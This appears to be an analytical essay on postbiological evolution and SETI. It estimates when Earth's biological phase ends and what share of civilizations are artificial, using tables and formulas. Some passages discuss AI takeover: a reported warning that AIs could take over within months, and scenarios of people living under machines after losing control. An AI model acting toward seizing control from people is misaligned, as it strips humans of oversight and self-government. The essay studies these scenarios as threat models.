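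But if replacement means extinction, a few dissenters may be enough to prevent it. The longer the process takes, the more they matter, because their descendants make up a growing share of the population. Suppose that one in a thousand of the ten billion people belong to communities that reject uploading. If these communities grow by 1% a year while the rest of the population declines by 1% a year, they would go from ten million people to a majority of the biological population after about 345 years. By then the total would have fallen to about 630 million, but it would rise from there and return to ten billion in year 690.

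The calculation assumes that the children stay. If so many left to be uploaded that the communities stopped growing, the biological population would level off at ten million instead of recovering. If even more left, it would die out, though later than everyone else. The communities would also need land, food and protection from machines competing for the same resources. A government could set aside a reserve for them, as in the earlier example of the thousand islanders, and protect it while it could enforce the rules, but once people had lost control of their civilization, the reserve would last only as long as the machines left it alone.

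## How the choice of end point changes the interval and the argument

Earth's biological phase may have ended in 2023, or it may last until after the year 4300, depending on the end point and the assumptions. The table lists the main estimates in order. They come from people who disagree with one another.

| Years after 1900 | End point | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | Human-level AI | It is enough to handle an open-ended range of tasks, even poorly |
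| 126 | Human-level AI | It is enough to have the breadth and depth of an individual human |
| 127 | Superintelligence | Better software alone sustains an intelligence explosion, and nobody slows it |
| 140 | Superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments deliberately slow AI development |
| 145–150 | Replacement, by total welfare capacity | The first digital mind appears in 2040, and growth follows the survey medians |
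| 150 | Human-level AI | AI must beat 90th-percentile professionals, and an expert panel agrees before 2100 that it does |
| 176 | Superintelligence | It comes 50 years after the AI of 2026 |
| 216 | Human-level AI | AI must beat workers in every occupation, as forecast in 2023 |
| 283 | Replacement, by majority | Uploading at death starts in 2050, everyone accepts it, and uploads never copy themselves |
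| About 1,480 | Replacement, by majority | The same, but only one person in ten accepts |
| About 2,430 | Replacement, by extinction | A population of ten billion shrinks by 1% a year from 2026 |
| No date, possibly never | Loss of control | People can still take back the main decisions in 2026 |

This table puts superintelligence (year 127) before a strict form of human-level AI (year 150) because the forecasters who gave the first date expect much faster progress than the panel that gave the second. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, the panel's date will be far too late.

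The estimates for loss of control are vaguer. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw potential for AIs to take over within six to 12 months, which would be in year 127. Christiano was warning of a possibility, and he called for a pause to prevent it.

A civilization can reach the end points in many orders. Two rival states might lose control to automated defenses 30 years before anyone builds human-level AI. A species that improves its own neurons could become superintelligent without ever building a thinking machine. People who keep twenty billion slow, obedient digital minds would be outnumbered while still governing themselves, perhaps forever. There are only a few constraints on the order. A machine must match people in nearly every cognitive field before it can far exceed them in those fields, and biological beings can't keep control after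 they are extinct.

### Three premises

The argument that most intelligence is artificial needs three premises:

- Arrival: human-level AI follows radio within a few centuries.
- Succession: biological minds soon stop being the civilization's main intelligence.
- Longevity: the machines then last far longer than the biological phase did.

Dick did not distinguish the arrival of machine intelligence from its replacement of biological intelligence. He claimed that cultural evolution "would have produced something far beyond biological intelligence", which could describe one machine in a laboratory or a planet run by machines.

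The evidence that human-level AI arrives soon after radio is good, at least on Earth. Human-level AI took 126 years or less by the lenient definitions, and even the latest forecast in the table is 216 years. But one planet can't show what is typical, since another species might use radio for thousands of years before making a computer.

None of this evidence establishes succession, because a civilization could build a machine as capable as its people and then ban it or keep it as a tool. Writers often move from human-level AI to succession without comment. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* suggests that postbiological evolution may be the seventh great stage in the history of life, after stages such as the invasion of the land. It would be "triggered" by AI at least equal to biological intelligence, along with inventions such as assembling objects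 molecule by molecule. But machines equal to biological minds would start such a stage only if something also caused them to replace those minds.

In their Scientific American article, Rees and Livio write that few people doubt that machines will gradually surpass or enhance more of our abilities, and that "the only question is when". They describe a brief organic phase before the machines take over. They expect machine thought to swamp ours because chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, while computers escape those limits. Although computers have physical limits too, this is a good argument that machines will eventually do most of the thinking, but a much weaker one that they will be in charge.

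AI experts don't seem to think that the arrival of AGI guarantees a change as large as the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where the top level is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave that level an 11% chance. Their median forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%). The comparison is loose, since it mixes averages with medians and the largest effects could take years to follow. Still, it suggests that many of the futures in which they expect AGI by then don't include a change that large.

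*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) states that a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological if civilizations commonly develop machines that outlast their creators or expand into new niches.

### Can the Intelligence Principle fill the gap?

Dick's Intelligence Principle is the best candidate for connecting arrival to succession. It holds that cultures evolve mainly because people try to preserve, extend and pass on their knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick argued that people and societies seek knowledge because it gives them an advantage. He also pointed out that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other human species through greater intelligence, and expected competition to have the same effect on cultures.

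If "can" in the principle means "is technically able to", the principle probably has exceptions. Many countries forbid doctors to edit the genes of embryos that will become children, even though this might one day raise intelligence. Balbi and Ćirković note that people today could arguably build larger pyramids than the ancient Egyptians did, but have no motive to. Intelligence is more useful than a pyramid, so the motive to improve it will be more common, but a society could still have stronger reasons not to. If "can" also means that the society is willing, the principle has no exceptions, but it no longer predicts anything.

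Competition makes the principle more convincing, because two rival states each have a reason to build better machines before the other does. A single planetary government has no such rival, and civilizations hundreds of light-years apart can hardly compete.

Biological beings might stay in charge even if every society improves its intelligence as far as possible. The civilization with an obedient superintelligence has followed the Intelligence Principle about as far as anyone could, and its people still decide what happens. The principle therefore gives much stronger support to the prediction that machines will do most of the thinking than to the prediction that they will take control or become the majority.

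Increasing intelligence might also lead somewhere other than machines. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, argues that a hypothetical unlimited intellect, with immortality and perfect communion between minds, would not need technological civilization. This is too speculative to count for much, since nobody knows how such an intellect could arise. Dick allowed that genetic engineering might be another route to greater intelligence, but thought the structure of the human brain would limit it.

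The best support for succession is the length of time available. Suppose a biological civilization has a constant chance per century of giving way to machines and doesn't die out first.

| Chance per century | Machines within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Over 99.9% |

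Dick wrote that a civilization more than 1,000 years old has "almost certainly" made the transition. If that means 95% certain, the chance of transition must be about 26% per century, and the Intelligence Principle gives no reason to choose that number. But even at 0.1% per century, the transition is nearly certain within a million years. A surviving civilization could avoid it only if the chance kept falling, for instance because its ban on thinking machines became steadily harder to break.

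So the principle does not show that succession comes soon, but it may not need to. If machines last a billion years, they would account for nearly all of the civilization's history even if succession were delayed by a million years.

### Slow replacement without lasting control

The opposite mistake is to conclude that biological minds will stay in charge for thousands of years because they might take that long to disappear. In the table's last dated row, the last person dies around year 2,430. If AI had seized control in year 127, people would have lived under machines for about 95% of those 2,430 years.

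A majority doesn't guarantee control. In 1900, fewer than 200,000 British people ruled nearly 300 million Indians. The British depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and Indians eventually took power back. Machines that could run everything themselves would not depend on people in this way.

Dick states that biological technological civilizations are limited to a few thousand years, and Rees remarks that a flesh-and-blood civilization may be detectable for a few thousand years. Both figures are easy to misread as estimates of how long biological beings stay in control. They could be right for how long those beings survive but far too high for how long they have control.

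### One civilization in a million

To see how much the end point matters to the whole argument, let B be the length of the biological phase and P the length of the machine phase that follows. The biological share of the civilization's time is:

B/(B + P)

If every civilization follows the same course and new ones have appeared at a steady rate for long enough, this is also the share of existing civilizations that are biological at any moment.

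| Biological phase, B | Share if P is a billion years | Share if P is a million years | Share if P is 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 years | 1.3 in ten million | 0.013% | 12% |
| 1,000 years | One in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 years | One in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |

Dick's figure of one in a million is in the first column of shares. He assumed that civilizations can overcome mass extinctions. If they can't, he reasoned, they last at most tens of millions of years. If a civilization lasted ten million years instead of a billion, the biological share would be one in 10,000.

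If the machines last a billion years, the choice of end point barely affects the conclusion. Lengthening the biological phase from 130 years to 10,000 makes the biological share about 77 times as large, but it is still only one in 100,000. Biological beings would have to last a billion years too for their share to reach half.

The choice of end point matters a great deal when the machine phase is short. If that phase lasts 1,000 years, most civilizations are artificial if the biological phase ends after 130 years, but biological if it ends after 10,000. Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that civilizations typically last at most about 5,000 years. The biological share would then be at least 2.6% for a biological phase of 130 years and at least 20% for one of 1,000.

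The machine phase could be short for several reasons. In Garrett's war scenario it hardly begins, because the machines are destroyed along with their makers. Machines might also fight one another or fail to maintain themselves. Ćirković (2018) argues in *Post-postbiological evolution?* that the postbiological phase may not be final, because many postbiological civilizations would eventually reintegrate with the living universe, until the products of their culture were indistinguishable from nature. It is unclear whether such a civilization would count as biological again, since he uses a much broader idea of biology by that point.

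### When some civilizations stay biological

The formula assumes that machines replace biological minds in every civilization. Suppose instead that this happens in only a fraction q of civilizations, and that the others stay biological for B′ years and then end. The biological share becomes:

(qB + (1 − q)B′)/(q(B + P) + (1 − q)B′)

The top line is the average biological time per civilization, and the bottom line is the average total time. If q is 0.9 and both P and B′ are a billion years, the civilizations that stay biological contribute an average of 100 million years to an average total of about a billion, so the biological share is about 10%. Changing B from 130 to 10,000 years barely affects this share, because it adds less than 9,000 years to the 100 million in the top line.

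| Fraction replaced, q | Biological lifespan of the others, B′ | Biological share if B is 1,000 years and P is a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A billion years | 10% |
| 0.5 | A billion years | 50% |
| 0.9 | A million years | About one in 9,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 years | About one in 10,000 |

The last row shows that nearly all the civilizations in existence can be artificial even if 99 out of 100 stay biological, provided the 99 end early and the hundredth leaves machines that last a billion years. Dick cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that civilization has a 70% chance of lasting another five centuries. If 30% of civilizations ended before any machines took over, the biological share would hardly change, because civilizations that short-lived would add little to the number existing at any time.

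The conclusion is in doubt only if some biological civilizations last about as long as the machines do, which is a demanding condition. For a civilization to have even a 50% chance of staying biological for a billion years, its chance of giving way to machines would have to average less than about one in 14 million per century. But the longevity premise requires similar stability from the machines for them to survive that long. Anyone who thinks machines can be this stable should explain why no biological society could be.

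In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) ran simulations that included a version of q. They drew each factor of the Drake equation at random from a wide range and calculated the number of detectable civilizations separately for biological and artificial intelligence. The calculation for AI included an additional filter, because not every species that can communicate between stars also builds an AI that can.

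| Scenario | Typical lifetimes (medians) | Biological intelligences in the Milky Way (median) | Artificial intelligences (median) | Runs counted as dominated by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Biological 1,000 years, AI a million | 0.46 | 0.68 | 48% |
| Equal lifetimes | Both a million years | 68 | 0.68 | 48% |
| Long-lived AI | Biological 1,000 years, AI 100 million | 0.46 | 103 | 75% |

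When the two kinds of intelligence have equal lifetimes, biological ones are 100 times as common, yet AI still "dominates" in 48% of the runs and biology in only 29%. This is because De Visscher decided in advance to count a run as dominated by AI whenever it contains more than one artificial intelligence, however many biological ones it has. De Visscher justifies this rule on the grounds that AI would cross thousands of light-years in fast jumps and then fill in the space around each new base. The simulations therefore assume that AI replaces biology on a galactic scale, so they can't be evidence for it.

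The filter also appears stricter than De Visscher describes. When lifetimes are equal, the stated range should make AI about ten times rarer at the median, but in the results it is 100 times rarer, both at the median and at the two extremes. Correcting this would make AI more common and so strengthen the paper's conclusion.

The assumption of rapid expansion is open to dispute. *Against the Empire* (2008) adopts the Intelligence Principle but argues that advanced civilizations need not expand, because the change to a postbiological form removes most, if not all, biological motives. The same reasoning might also weaken the Intelligence Principle, because if the urge to compete disappears with biology, machines might stop improving their intelligence once they have enough.

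### Why searches favor long-lived civilizations

A search for civilizations can find only those whose signals are reaching Earth now, and long-lived ones are more likely to be among them. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares this to visiting an old forest. Trees that live for more than 1,000 years might be only 1% of all the trees that ever grow there, but 10% of those standing on any given day.

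The effect can be very large. If 99 civilizations last 1,000 years each and one lasts a million, the 99 last a combined 99,000 years, so a civilization that exists at a random moment has a 91% chance of being the long-lived kind.

Kipping and colleagues assumed that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If the mean lifetime is τ and the chance of detection is proportional to the lifetime L, then the mean lifetime of the civilizations we detect is:

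mean of L² / mean of L = 2τ²/τ = 2τ

Detected civilizations therefore last twice as long on average as civilizations in general. They are also likely to be older than ours if the mean lifetime could plausibly exceed about 2.7 times our present age. That threshold is roughly 340 years if we count our age from 1900. Under the exponential distribution, a civilization's risk of ending stays the same as it ages. The researchers chose this distribution mainly for simplicity, though it also roughly fits the fossil record of how long families of species survive.

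This bias favors machines if they last longer than biological beings, but B/(B + P) already includes it, because the formula gives the share at a random moment, when long phases are overrepresented. Correcting Dick's one in a million for longevity would count the effect twice.

The duration that matters to a search is the signal's, which need not match the lifespan of whoever made it. Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light-years of Earth. They gave every order of magnitude of duration up to a billion years the same probability, and found that most of the detectable technosignatures had lasted a very long time. Some could be relics that outlived both the biological beings and their machines.

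The bias can disappear if long-lasting signals are rare enough. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, point out that a transmitter needs energy and maintenance for as long as it runs, so short transmissions may greatly outnumber long ones. They assumed that the number of signals lasting L years is proportional to 1/L^α, so a larger α makes long signals rarer. If new signals start at a steady rate, the chance of detecting a signal is proportional to L, so the number detected is proportional to L/L^α.

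If α is 1, the signals we detect could easily last hundreds of millions of years. If α is 3, the distribution of detected signals over duration L is proportional to 1/L². With a minimum duration of one year, the chance that a detected signal lasts longer than L years is then about 1/L, so 95% of detected signals last less than 20 years. The shift from long to short signals happens around α = 2. Nobody knows the true value of α, so it isn't safe to assume that the first signal we find will be ancient.

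Kipping and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would reverse if civilizations became so much harder to detect as they aged that long-lived ones were less likely to be detected overall. They doubt this because, although humanity's radio leakage has declined, its satellites, pollution and energy use could remain visible. But if Garrett is right that detection windows are short, a machine phase of a billion years might add almost nothing to the time in which we could detect the civilization.

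Brightness could also affect which civilizations we detect more than longevity does. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, observes that giants make up less than 1% of stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye, because they can be seen from so far away. He suggests that the first civilization we detect may likewise be unusually "loud", and perhaps close to its end. A global nuclear war would be the brightest possible signal from a civilization like ours.

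Suppose a civilization is loud for one millionth of its lifetime and releases 1% of its lifetime energy in that period. It is then 10,000 times as bright as usual. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so we could see it 100 times as far away, in a volume a million times as large. The larger volume exactly offsets the short duration, so if loud civilizations were any brighter, we would be more likely to discover them than quiet ones.

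The same calculation applies to Dick's one in a million. If biological civilizations were 10,000 times as bright as machine civilizations in the signal we were looking for, we would be equally likely to find either kind. If the search reached beyond the thickness of the Milky Way's disk, biological civilizations would need to be brighter still, because the number of stars in range would grow more slowly with distance.

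### Matching the end point to the question

A radio search finds whoever or whatever is transmitting. For predicting what a search would find, a biological phase therefore ends when the biological beings go extinct or stop producing signals we can detect, whichever happens first. A civilization can develop human-level AI and superintelligence without either of these happening.

The answer depends on how often each kind of civilization produces signals we can detect, as well as on the share of civilizations that are biological. Dick thought that machines would be more interested in receiving signals than in sending them, at least to creatures like us. If one civilization in a million is biological and transmits, and only one machine civilization in a million transmits, about half the civilizations we could hear would be biological. However, machines could also produce detectable signals by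 accident. In Scientific American, Rees and Livio expect any signal we find to be a byproduct, or even a malfunction, of a machine far beyond our comprehension.

Loss of control is the right end point if the question is who decides. It matters to anyone who wants to negotiate with a civilization or predict whether it will reply, because the beings we hear from may not be the ones making the decisions. It also gives the most relevant length for Earth's biological phase if the concern is how long people will govern themselves. That length can't be calculated from slow changes in birth rates and uploading.

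Replacement by majority is the end point to use when the question is what most minds are made of. Dick's definition uses this end point, although his claim about most *intelligence* could also mean that machines do most of the thinking. Counting minds and measuring how much thinking they do can give different answers, as they do for the planet with eight billion people and ten million fast digital minds.
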